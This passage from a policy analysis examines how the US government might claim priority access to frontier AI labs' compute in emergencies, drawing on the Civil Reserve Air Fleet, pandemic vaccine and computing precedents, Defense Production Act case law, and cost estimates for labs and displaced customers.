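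A lawyer could adapt those terms to a secure data center fairly easily, but the government would be asking for a benefit that its money did not create. The cargo door that the military paid for makes an airliner more useful in an emergency, whereas better protection for the weights does not make a model any faster at searching the utilities' software.

### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

A reserve contract can also leave the government with capacity that does not work. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services chose Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland vaccine maker, to run one of three centers that would make vaccines in a pandemic. The government agreed to contribute about $163 million, and Emergent expanded its Bayview plant in Baltimore. In June 2020 the department placed another order, worth $628 million, mostly to reserve capacity for COVID-19 vaccines. Emergent then agreed to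 make the main ingredient of both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at Bayview.

Officials had warnings about the Bayview plant. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found quality-control problems there in April 2020. That June, an official in the federal vaccine program reported that the plant would need more trained staff and close monitoring. The plant had little experience with production on this scale.

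In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own vaccine, enough for about 15 million doses. The FDA had not yet authorized Emergent's plant, so the batch never reached patients. In April the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of producing its vaccine there and had AstraZeneca's production moved elsewhere. Emergent stopped making new material at the FDA's request. Inspectors reported that the plant was dirty, that staff had not followed procedures to prevent contamination, and that Emergent had not thoroughly investigated the contamination.

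Production resumed only in late July, and the government and Emergent ended the contract in November. House investigators concluded in May 2022 that quality failures at Emergent had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. The government had reserved the plant years in advance and paid again when the pandemic came, but the plant made no new vaccine for more than three months of it.

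The government had bought access to production lines, which did not guarantee usable doses. Inspection alone would not have solved the problem. Inspectors found faults in 2020, but officials had few other plants to choose from and went ahead. A realistic trial before the pandemic, with payment dependent on passing, would have given Emergent a reason to fix the faults while there was time. It would also have given the government time to find another supplier.

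CRAF had a smaller failure of this kind. By 1990 airlines had pledged 31 aircraft as air ambulances, but each needed a conversion kit. Only one prototype kit existed when the Gulf crisis began, and the builder had finished ten kits by the end of the war. Passenger flights went much better, because airlines carry passengers every day and already carried troops in peacetime.

A lab's promise needs the same kind of trial. A government that had reserved 12,000 chips could require the lab to free them one weekend at short notice, run its current model on a realistic search for software flaws, and put the promised engineers on call. The government would have to repeat the trial when the lab released a new model, since success with the old model might be weak evidence that the new one would work.

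### Where the aircraft analogy holds for compute

Several people have proposed a CRAF for compute, and the economics are similar. The owner earns money from the aircraft or chips between emergencies, so the government does not have to buy a reserve that mostly sits idle. According to a RAND study that the Congressional Research Service cites, the military already needs an airlift fleet with four to five times the capacity it uses on an average day. Idle AI chips would be an even worse purchase than idle aircraft because they become outdated much faster.

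CRAF's stages could work for compute too. If the government needs 12,000 chips of a common type, it can take 3,000 from each of four companies, and none of them loses many customers to the others. This depends on the chips being roughly interchangeable, as long-range airliners are within limits. In 1990, for example, several airlines tried to turn passenger planes into freighters by laying plywood over the floors, but crews had to load them by hand for hours, and the military soon gave up.

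Frontier models are much less interchangeable. If only one lab's model can find the flaws in the utilities' software, the government cannot spread the burden, so that lab's customers bear all of it. Rivals could win those customers in the meantime.

When a CRAF activation ends, an airline gets its aircraft back with some more engine wear. A lab would get its chips back in much the same condition, but it would have lost weeks of training. A transfer of model weights is much harder to reverse, so a reserve contract modeled on CRAF suits chip time and inference better than it suits weight transfers.

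The comparison is also weak because frontier labs depend far less on government business. CRAF airlines carry more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo day to day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and some charter airlines get much of their revenue from this work. CRAF airlines received about $2 billion in fiscal 2012 alone, ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic.

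Government business can also disappear for political reasons, as it did when President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A lab might reasonably refuse to pledge capacity in return for contracts that a dispute could end. Security support would be more durable, at least for buildings and equipment, which the government could not easily take back. But it would not give the lab and the government the regular practice in working together that airlines and the military get from peacetime flights, so a reserve contract based on it would have to schedule that practice separately.

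## Turning commercial AI compute over to government work

A rated order or a reserve contract can put an agency first in line for AI chips. The agency still has to move its data and software onto those chips and give its staff access before the emergency ends. The United States did this mainly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the work was open scientific research. But much of what a government would want from a lab during a war or a foreign cyberattack is classified, and ordinary commercial data centers may not handle classified data.

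### The COVID-19 consortium

In March 2020 federal agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which matched researchers with time on supercomputers and cloud systems. It set up a working procedure within a week, partly by borrowing the National Science Foundation's process for reviewing proposals. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the consortium grew to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops of computing power. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Supercomputer ratings usually assume more precise arithmetic than AI models need, so this total is not directly comparable with AI chip ratings. Members reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects.

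The members volunteered their machines and signed no formal partnership agreements. This saved time at the start but left rights over the results unsettled. The consortium therefore supported only research that scientists could publish openly, and private companies' work on treatments mostly did not qualify. The Council also lists cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection among the uses this arrangement could not support, so the consortium would have had to turn away the Energy Department's search of the utilities' software.

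Volunteering also meant heavier workloads for staff, and other scientific projects had to wait while the machines ran pandemic research. People accepted this in 2020 because they shared a sense of urgency. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon, or one afraid of losing customers to a rival, might be less willing to volunteer.

### The plan for a national reserve

In October 2021 the Council published a blueprint for a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, which it compared to CRAF and the merchant marine. A program office would sign agreements with computing providers in advance, write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would oversee it.

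The blueprint would sensibly keep reserve capacity in use between emergencies. When a federally funded computing center installs a new system, the government would pay for extra capacity, which the center would use for its own work in normal times. In return, the center would give the reserve a much larger share of the whole system in an emergency. Based on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, the Council estimated that the extra capacity would need to be 20%. For example, a center that needed 10,000 chips would install 12,000 and might owe the reserve 6,000 of them in a crisis. The program office and the software linking the providers would each cost about $2 million a year, on top of the 20%. For commercial cloud companies, the Council suggested only that officials explore ways to reimburse them.

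Seven organizations and individuals answered the government's request for comments on the idea. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, argued that providers should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need. It also warned that an emergency could disrupt the reserve's machines. That is a serious risk in the utilities case, because data centers draw power from the grid the hackers are attacking.

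The government tested the idea in a one-day discussion exercise on 21 August 2024. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes how 20 experts, mainly from government agencies and national laboratories, worked through two scenarios. One was a huge spill of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay, and the other was an eruption of Mount Rainier, which participants considered at one week and again at six months. No companies took part, because the sponsor wanted to hear from the government first.

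The participants did not settle how large a crisis should activate the reserve, or whether it should support only research or also operations such as planning evacuation routes. They considered legal authority a bigger obstacle than technology, because agencies could solve technical problems fairly quickly, but permission to share resources could take months even in a crisis and might require action by Congress or the President. One participant said NASA would need emergency authority to admit users who were not already in its systems.

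This finding may not apply to a claim on a lab. The participants were thinking about agencies lending one another machines in disasters where most of the data is not secret, and Cohen and Patel acknowledge that they did not focus on technical requirements. A reserve contract could settle most questions of permission between an agency and a company in advance. Security would be a much larger problem than in either scenario.

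The reserve now has a pilot program office, whose members include the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Institutes of Health. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists the 2024 exercise and a March 2025 workshop as the office's activities. The office does not appear to have signed up any commercial capacity.

### Priority access in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends a wartime claim on commercial computing. It calls for agreements, led by the Defense Department, with cloud companies, operators of computing infrastructure and "other relevant private sector entities" to "codify priority access to ..." (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The phrase "other relevant private sector entities" is broad enough to include a frontier lab.

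The provision covers computing resources but does not mention models, so a company could satisfy it by supplying only chips, which would be little use to an agency that needed a particular lab's model. The provision's stated aim is to prepare the Defense Department for "a significant conflict", so it would not clearly help the Energy Department protect private utilities, even if the President declared the cyberattack a national emergency. It also does not specify what the companies would receive in return.

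Trump's AI Action Plan recommends actions but does not order them, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*. No priority-access agreement appears to be public, though the Defense Department may have signed one without announcing it. The May 2026 agreements put companies' AI systems on classified networks, according to The Tech Portal's *US Defense Department signs contracts with Nvidia, Microsoft and AWS* (2026), but they seem to concern everyday use.

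The Army has come closer to trading government support for compute. In March 2026 it conditionally selected investment firms to build commercial data centers on unused land at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Nieberg (2026) reported in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* that the developers would get the land and the Army would get access to computing power. In November the Pentagon invited bids for power plants and data centers at nine military sites. The Russian trade publication ServerNews reported in *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026) that the projects must be able to supply power for 14 days if the public grid fails. That would cover two of the three weeks in the utilities case.

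### Three proposals from 2026

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a version of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) for AI chips in The Hill in April 2026. Her article, reposted in full on QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), starts from the rule that classified work must run in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. The military could stockpile enough chips in such facilities for a war, but they might sit idle between crises, and buying them would push up prices for everyone else. Carroll would instead let the military temporarily run classified work in commercial data centers. Software would control who could see the data and ensure that none remained afterward.

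Carroll points out that Google already uses software controls to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. Classified data is harder to protect this way, and she recommends funding research to make it possible, which suggests that the method is not ready yet. She concedes that software controls are not foolproof, but argues that in a fast-moving war, the risk of a leak might be smaller than the risk of waiting weeks to retrain a model that the military needs in days.

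In August the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve. Under the plan, which Andreas Theodoropoulos presented, the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers in peacetime and have them secured and certified, so that they could switch to classified work in a war. The plan relies less on unproven technology than Carroll's proposal, but the company would always have to keep part of its data center up to military standards, even while ordinary customers were using it.

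OpenAI wants a more permanent arrangement. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked congressional leaders in May to secure a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators under government control. His example was the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because the government already had the machine. OpenAI would benefit from dedicated government compute because it could sell its models for use there without taking chips from its other customers. But the example also addresses Carroll's worry about idle stockpiles, because a government machine can do useful work between emergencies.

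### How many chips a war might need

The Special Competitive Studies Project supports its proposal with figures from the 2026 war with Iran. During the first 38 days, US forces used the Maven Smart System to choose and strike targets, and daily use of AI rose by 4,425% to a peak of 20 billion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes.

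Twenty billion tokens a day averages about 231,000 a second. The number of chips needed depends on how many tokens each chip can process per second, which varies enormously with the model, the chip and how the operator runs them. The table shows the number needed at three assumed rates and compares each with a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is the size of the hypothetical lab's stock in the earlier worked example and a reasonable size for a large commercial cluster.

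| Assumed tokens per second per chip | Chips needed | Share of a 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 23,100 | 23% |
| 100 | About 2,300 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | About 230 | 0.2% |

A rate of 10 might describe eight chips running a very large model for one user at 80 tokens a second. Operators usually get much higher rates by processing many users' requests together, so the other two rows are probably more realistic. If so, the busiest day of the war would have needed only a few percent of one large cluster.

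The estimate could easily be too low. Military use is unlikely to be even through the day, and if half the tokens came in four hours, the rate in those hours would be about 694,000 a second, three times the average. A model that used ten times as much computing per token would need roughly ten times as many chips. Secret and Top Secret networks also generally have to be separate, so idle chips on one cannot handle extra demand on the other.

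The estimate could also be too high, because models read text much faster than they write it. Suppose a chip can read 2,000 tokens a second or write 200. Writing all 20 billion tokens would take almost 1,160 chips, but reading 90% of them and writing the rest would take only about 220. A system that sifts through intelligence reports probably reads far more than it writes.

The estimate does not include training. Carroll is mainly concerned with retraining models as battlefield conditions change, which she says often takes thousands of chips. The total compute needed therefore depends on how often commanders need new models as well as how often they use existing ones. The Special Competitive Studies Project also expects a war with China to need far more compute than the Pentagon is planning for.

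The military handled those 20 billion tokens without a Strategic Compute Reserve, so they are not direct evidence of a shortage. The size of the increase is better evidence for a reserve. If the 4,425% refers to the peak day, use had been about 440 million tokens a day before the war and rose about 45-fold. The 20% of extra capacity in the 2021 blueprint would have been far too little without displacing other work. If the government had bought enough chips for the peak in advance, it would have used only about 2% of them before the war, unless it found other work for them.

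### Getting a data center ready

Some emergency work does not need a classified system. The utilities' software is confidential, but much of it probably isn't classified, so the lab could search it for flaws on its ordinary machines, with strict limits on who sees the results. Government analysts could then use their own network to compare the flaws with classified intelligence about the hackers. If the Energy Department divided the job this way, work could begin as soon as the lab freed the chips. The department would have to protect the list of flaws carefully, since the hackers would find it very useful.

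The first obstacle to classified work is security accreditation, an official decision that a system may hold data at a given level of secrecy. Officials have to examine the building, network, software and the people who run them. They could hardly do this properly for a large commercial data center within a three-week emergency, particularly if the building needed new walls or locks. They could instead accredit one hall beforehand and update the approval whenever the lab changed its chips or software, which might be often.

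Isolating a hall used for classified work from the rest of a data center is difficult. The chips in a large cluster usually share storage, network equipment and management software with thousands of others. If the smallest section an AI lab can isolate has 16,000 chips, a government that needs 12,000 will take all 16,000 out of commercial use. The lab must also copy its model into the isolated hall and protect that copy. When the emergency ends, the lab has to show that no classified data remains. Chip memory generally clears when the power goes off, but storage drives keep their data, so the lab might have to destroy them.

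Moving the data in can take minutes or days, depending on its size. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a terabyte, enough to hold a great deal of software code, in about 13 minutes. A petabyte takes more than nine days, and an archive of satellite images could easily exceed that size. The link must also use encryption approved for classified data. Participants in the 2024 exercise recalled that access to relevant data had already been a challenge during the pandemic, when secrecy was less of an obstacle.

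The lab then needs staff who are allowed to enter the hall. Carroll notes that classified data centers employ only US citizens, whereas foreign nationals may work in commercial ones. Chips and cables fail regularly in a large cluster, so someone with a security clearance has to be on site at all hours. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so ten posts would take at least 42 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. A lab cannot hire that many people and get them cleared after an attack begins, but it could name them in a reserve contract and have the government clear them early.

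The Pentagon is planning secure facilities where AI companies could train models on classified data, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek report of a story in MIT Technology Review. The government would own the data, and some cleared company employees might have limited access to it. The trained model could reveal what it had learned, such as an agent's name, to military users without the right clearance. After such a job, a lab could therefore get its chips back but probably not the new weights, and it could not use those weights to serve its customers.

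Interrupting the lab's own work is relatively easy. To free inference chips, the lab stops sending them new requests and waits for the current ones to finish, although some automated tasks now run for hours. Training runs regularly save their progress. If a run on 60,000 chips saves once an hour, an unplanned stop loses half an hour of work on average, or 30,000 chip-hours. With a few minutes' notice, the lab can save first and lose almost nothing. Restarting on fewer chips takes more work, because engineers have to divide the model and its data among them differently, so the lab should test this in advance.

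Government support for security could help with several of these obstacles. The walls, isolated networks and vetted staff that protect a lab's weights also make it easier to accredit the building for classified work, so this support would help create the capacity that the government later claimed in an emergency. But a lab could protect its weights well from intruders and disloyal employees and still not be allowed to process classified files, because accreditation also requires keeping the government's secrets from loyal employees who have no clearance.

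### Whether chips or accreditation is scarcer

The Center for a New American Security wrote in May 2026 that American AI companies could not get enough chips and that manufacturing was becoming the main limit on new computing capacity (CNAS (2026)). This was despite plans by five large technology companies to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

A government with a priority claim can take existing chips from other users instead of waiting for new ones, but it cannot use a rated order to obtain an accredited building or cleared technicians if the company has none. Accredited capacity is therefore probably scarcer than chips for classified work in the first weeks of an emergency.

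The evidence for this is indirect because the number of AI chips in accredited facilities is not public. The Pentagon has requested nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project. Lehane cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. Spending on this scale suggests officials see a serious gap, although it also covers chips the agencies would need in any case.

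Companies are adding accredited capacity. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services launched a cloud for industry's classified work at the Secret level (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). An agency could use such capacity quickly if the cloud had enough AI chips and the right model already installed. The agency could not use a Secret system for Top Secret work.

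In a long war with China, the shortage of chips could become the larger problem. The military would have had time to accredit more buildings, and its demand for training and inference would probably have grown well beyond what it was in the Iran war. Fighting around Taiwan could also cut off the supply of new advanced chips, so broken chips would be hard to replace.

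## What a claim costs the lab and its customers

When a lab gives the government chips that are already in use, it has some choice about who loses access to them.

A lab would probably delay its least urgent work first. AI companies sell discounted processing for jobs that can wait hours, and those jobs could run a few days late. The lab could then slow its free chatbot, lower subscribers' usage limits, or move some users to a smaller model. Subscribers who get slower answers still pay the same monthly fee, but businesses that pay per request don't pay for requests the lab can't serve. Losing a fifth of its inference chips might therefore reduce a lab's sales by much less than a fifth at first.

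Large customers often have service guarantees. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a lab that cut off a customer completely would break it within an hour. The usual remedy is a credit against future bills. A customer that only gets slower service may have no remedy, depending on whether the guarantee covers speed.

The lab could spare its customers by taking the chips from training. In the earlier example, this delayed a new model by six days. If the lab expected the model to add $10 billion a year in sales, the delay would cost it about $164 million in sales, and possibly more if a rival released a similar model first.

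The lab does worst if the agency orders chips from the lab's cloud company instead. The government then pays the cloud company, while the lab loses chips it was renting. The lab would presumably stop paying rent on them, but it normally expects to earn more from the chips than it pays in rent.

### The liability shield

Section 707 of the DPA protects a supplier that breaks other contracts by obeying a rated order. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A lab can therefore comply with an order before disputing whether inference is a "service".

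The leading case on section 707 arose from the Vietnam War. Eastern Air Lines had agreed to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, later McDonnell Douglas, for about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late, and Eastern won a judgment of about $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas blamed the war, because its suppliers of engines and landing gear had put military orders first. Officials had often obtained this priority by informal pressure, but the trial judge told the jury that only formal orders could excuse a delay.

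An appeals court reversed the judgment in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*. Judge Ainsworth (1976) held that section 707 also covers informal requests that the government has the power to enforce. He reasoned that a narrower rule would encourage suppliers to insist on paperwork when the military needed speed. A lab that acted on a phone call might therefore be safe, but only if the caller's office had the authority to enforce the request, which it might not have during a lapse in the Act. The decision does not bind courts in California, where several frontier labs are based, so a careful lab would still ask for a written order.

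The liability protection covers only losses that the government's priorities caused. Eastern argued that bad management at Douglas had caused the delays, and the appeals court ordered a new trial instead of excusing every late plane. A lab whose service was failing before the order arrived would face the same argument. It would need records of which customers lost chips to the government and when.

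The ruling could also help companies that build products on a lab's model. The court was willing to excuse McDonnell Douglas for delays that began with its suppliers, so a software company could argue that its own failures resulted "indirectly" from the order to the lab. It would be safer with a contract clause that lists government priorities as an excuse for delay. McDonnell Douglas's contracts listed "governmental priorities", so the court held that it did not have to prove the priorities were unforeseeable. General wording about events beyond a supplier's control usually covers only unforeseen ones, and after the AI Action Plan's public call for priority access, a lab could hardly call a claim on its compute unforeseeable.

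Section 707 does not make the government reimburse a company that loses a lawsuit anyway. During the Vietnam War, the government used the DPA to obtain the herbicide Agent Orange from chemical companies, including Hercules and Thompson. Veterans later sued over its effects on their health, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson $3.1 million, and both asked the government to reimburse them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, six to two, in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The majority held that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity". It also doubted that an official would have promised open-ended repayment, because agencies may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the government might have implicitly accepted some of the risk because it allegedly compelled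 the companies to sign the contracts and knew more about the danger. A lab that wants a right to reimbursement should therefore get it in writing, under a statute that allows it.

The Court left open whether section 707 covers claims by anyone other than displaced customers. The Justice Department had argued that it does not. Suppose the lab's model shuts down a substation while searching the utilities' software, and a factory that loses power sues the lab. On the department's reading, section 707 would not protect the lab. The lab might still have the government contractor defense, which protects a company that follows government specifications and warns officials of dangers they don't know about. The lab could strengthen that defense by sharing its test results with officials before the job.

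It is also unclear whether the lab would owe service credits. The lab could argue that they are "damages or penalties" under Section 707, while the customer could argue that they are a price adjustment for service it did not receive. Section 707 does not entitle the lab to charge for service it failed to provide, and it does not stop a customer from leaving when its contract allows.

### Payment and compensation

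The lab may not charge the government more than it would for a comparable order, but they may disagree about what is comparable. A customer that commits to a year of service usually pays less than one that wants 12,000 chips tomorrow. The lab could reasonably charge the short-notice price if it charges other customers the same, but the agency might demand a volume discount. Neither price would compensate the lab for delays to a new model or the loss of angry customers.

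The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. A displaced customer would probably not qualify. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate, which kept the steelmaker from fulfilling a valuable contract with a buyer. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the buyer nothing.

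Unlike the steel buyer, a paper mill won compensation in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), because what it lost was property. The government had requisitioned a power company's electricity at Niagara Falls, cutting off water that the mill had a right to draw from the company's canal. Most of a lab's customers are like the steel buyer. A lab that leases particular machines from a cloud company has a better argument that it is like the mill, but a lease for an amount of computing that the cloud company could supply from any of its machines would be closer to the steel contract.

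The lab's own takings claim would be weak as long as it kept its machines and received its regular price, but much stronger if officials took over a data hall. After the Army ran a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could recover for the temporary loss of its customer routes as well as for the use of the plant. A lab could also seek compensation for a forced transfer of its weights, because *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) recognized that trade secrets can be property. *Hercules* does not help here because Thompson dropped its takings claim early in the case.

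Displaced customers therefore have little chance of recovering their losses from either the lab or the government.

### The Tepezza shortage

The best-documented recent example of such a loss involves Tepezza, which was the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, a condition that can cause double vision and threaten sight. Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza but relied on a contractor, Catalent, to produce the finished vials. Horizon had contracted for capacity at Catalent's plant in Bloomington, Indiana, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*.

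In December 2020 the federal vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, used the DPA to make Catalent prioritize COVID-19 vaccine production. Catalent canceled production slots that it had "previously guaranteed", according to Horizon Therapeutics. The capacity went to Moderna's vaccine, S&P Global reported. Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10% on the day it announced a drug shortage (Bloomberg, *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply*).

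The shortage lasted about three and a half months, from the end of December until Horizon Therapeutics relaunched the drug in mid-April. *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, estimated that about 2,000 patients may have waited longer, going more than four months without the drug. One woman had received six of her eight doses when supplies ran out. By the end of March her vision was blurring again, and she could no longer drive on freeways.

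Tepezza alone brought in $344 million in the last quarter of 2020. In the next quarter, all of Horizon's products together brought in $342.4 million, and the company lost $123.4 million. Horizon later said the shortage had hurt these results. The shortage may not explain the whole loss, because the company also bought another drugmaker, Viela Bio, that March (Horizon Therapeutics (2021)). Horizon also postponed two clinical trials of Tepezza, first to the second quarter of 2021 and then to the middle of the year.

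Tepezza sales recovered quickly, reaching $453.3 million in the second quarter, and Horizon Therapeutics raised its forecast for the year from more than $1.275 billion to more than $1.55 billion. Horizon said regulators had approved a process that produced more vials in each slot, so the recovery did not depend on the government giving up its priority. Horizon was also preparing to use a second manufacturer by the end of the year, which would reduce its dependence on Catalent, the manufacturer that had obeyed the order.

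In the AI case, the lab corresponds to Catalent, and a business that builds on the lab's model corresponds to Horizon. Horizon's patients had no other approved drug, so many were still waiting when supplies returned. A business can often switch to another lab's model in days or weeks, and may not switch back. Horizon's quick recovery is weak evidence that a lab's sales would recover too.

### What a month could cost

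In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. At that rate, a lab sells about $178 million of service a day, or $5.34 billion in 30 days. A claim that displaced 20% of sales over those 30 days would put about $1.07 billion in revenue at risk. That is more than five times the maximum value of Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon.

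The loss would be smaller if the lab had spare capacity. If idle chips covered a quarter of the government's order, the lab would displace only 15% of its sales, worth $801 million. The government would still pay for the whole order, which would be $1.07 billion at the price other customers pay, so the lab would come out $267 million ahead for the month. The table also shows the results if the government gets a 20% volume discount, or if it orders from the lab's cloud company and the lab receives nothing.

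| Case | Sales displaced in 30 days | Government payment to the lab | Gain or loss for the month | Sales lost in the next year if 10% of displaced business leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idle chips, full price | $1,068 million | $1,068 million | $0 | $1,300 million |
| No idle chips, 20% discount | $1,068 million | $855 million | −$214 million | $1,300 million |
| A quarter from idle chips, full price | $801 million | $1,068 million | +$267 million | $975 million |
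| A quarter from idle chips, 20% discount | $801 million | $855 million | +$53 million | $975 million |
| No idle chips, order goes to the cloud company | $1,068 million | $0 | −$1,068 million | $1,300 million |

The last column matters most. The government's payment doesn't cover any of the losses from displaced customers taking their business elsewhere. In the first case, those customers spend $13 billion a year, so if a tenth of that business leaves for a year, the lab loses $1.3 billion, more than all the sales it displaced during the emergency. Even in the best case, the $267 million gain disappears if just under 3% of the displaced business leaves for a year.

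Lasting losses could be smaller if chips remain scarce, because the lab could sell the freed capacity to customers who were waiting for it. They could be much larger if rivals have spare chips and offer customers discounts to switch. The two sides might disagree about the loss even after the event. In the *Eastern* case, the airline's expert estimated that late planes had cost it $23.4 million in profits, while the manufacturer's expert said the delays had saved it at least $1.3 million (Ainsworth).

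The $1.07 billion is also far more than the utilities job would probably cost. Running eight thousand chips for three weeks takes about 4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Even if the lab charged ten times as much for answers from its best model, the bill would be about $120 million. A claim on a fifth of a leading lab's sales would more likely come during a war, and the agency would need enough appropriated money to pay for it.

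### Hospitals and power utilities

Some of the displaced customers may provide critical services. Under DPAS, a hospital with an unrated order has no more priority than a studio generating video. The order to Catalent displaced Tepezza even though the drug's patients had a serious medical need.

If a lab knows who such customers are, it can protect them while taking only slightly more capacity from the others. In the earlier example with no idle inference chips, unrated customers lost 34% of their capacity. If hospitals and utilities used 2,000 of those customers' 35,000 chips and the lab exempted them, the other unrated customers would lose 36%.

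Finding the customers with critical uses could be harder. A hospital might buy record-keeping software from a company that reaches the lab's model through a cloud reseller, and the lab may see only the reseller's account. The lab would have to ask its customers in advance which of their uses are critical, and check the answers, since every customer would like an exemption.

The agency may not notice the problem either, given the blind spot about displaced orders that Russell reported. If the lab cannot avoid cutting off a hospital, it should tell the agency immediately. The agency could reduce its order, or Commerce could authorize a rating for the hospital's own order.

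In the utilities case, the security staff might already be using the lab's model to watch for intruders. If the Energy Department's order slowed that service, it could make the attack harder to stop.

### Foreign customers

A foreign bank's unrated order ranks the same as an American bank's, but the foreign bank has less influence over when Washington uses its power to claim priority. It may also not know about that power until the lab announces a reserve contract.

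Foreign customers could therefore leave before any emergency. Suppose they account for 40% of a lab's $65 billion run rate, and 5% of that business moves elsewhere when the lab announces the contract. The lab would lose $1.3 billion a year, even if the government never activated the claim. The 5% is an assumption. A contract that limited the government's claim might also reassure some customers, who now face an open-ended power.

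A foreign customer might ask the lab to serve it from a data center abroad, beyond the reach of DPAS. The lab could still move displaced American customers onto the same chips, so the customer would also need the lab to promise to reserve a stated amount of that capacity for it.

Section 707 may also give the lab less protection abroad. If a customer sued in London under a contract governed by English law, the court might look mainly at the contract's terms on government orders. Without a suitable clause, the lab could owe damages for obeying a US order, and after *Hercules* it could not count on the US government to reimburse it.

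Foreign governments are harder to reassure than banks, because some will want priority for their own emergencies. The European Union already has a similar power over favored chip plants. A lab could promise Washington first claim on its chips in the United States and another government first claim on its chips in that country, but it could not safely promise both governments first claim on the same engineers.

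## Writing the claim into a security-support agreement

Before drafting terms, the agency and the lab have to decide whether security support and the priority claim belong in the same agreement. Federal policy has so far kept them separate. The AI Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, recommends both priority access to computing and help for AI developers against hackers and insider threats, but does not connect the two. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gave agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. These can include threat intelligence, help with staff vetting and better physical protection for data centers. The memorandum attaches no claim on the companies' capacity.

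### One agreement or two

The main argument for putting the priority claim in the security-support agreement is fairness. If taxpayers pay a third of the cost of a hardened data center, the lab's owners get a more valuable company. It would then be strange for the Energy Department to wait behind a video studio for computing power while hackers were inside the power grid. Combining them is also practical, because government work would need many of the same data halls, guards and vetted engineers that protect the weights, so the government and the lab would have to discuss both subjects anyway.

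The main argument against tying security help to a priority claim is that some labs would turn the help down. Suppose promising priority would cost Lab A and Lab B $40 million a year each in lost business and inconvenience. Lab A values the security help at $200 million a year, and Lab B at $30 million. If the government offers help only with the claim attached, Lab A accepts, and the government saves the $40 million fee it would otherwise have paid for priority. Lab B refuses, and its weights stay poorly protected.

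That is a bad trade if Lab B's model is nearly as good as Lab A's, because a foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one. Valuations as low as Lab B's may be common because, as Nevo points out, a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

The government could instead give security help for free and pay a separate fee for priority. Both labs would accept, and it would cost the government $80 million a year. Congress could see what priority costs and cancel the fee without taking away the guards. But Congress would have to find the $80 million, and a fee for capacity that the government may never use is easy to cut.

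As a middle course, the government could give every willing lab the cheaper help, such as threat intelligence, and attach a claim only to expensive buildings where government work could run. The Defense Department's payments to equip private aircraft work roughly this way.

The June memorandum gives labs another reason to want two documents. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year at a time. A lab that had a dispute with the Pentagon over its usage policy could lose its service contract under this rule. If the same contract provided its security support, the lab could lose that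 too.

### Emergency access as a way in for attackers

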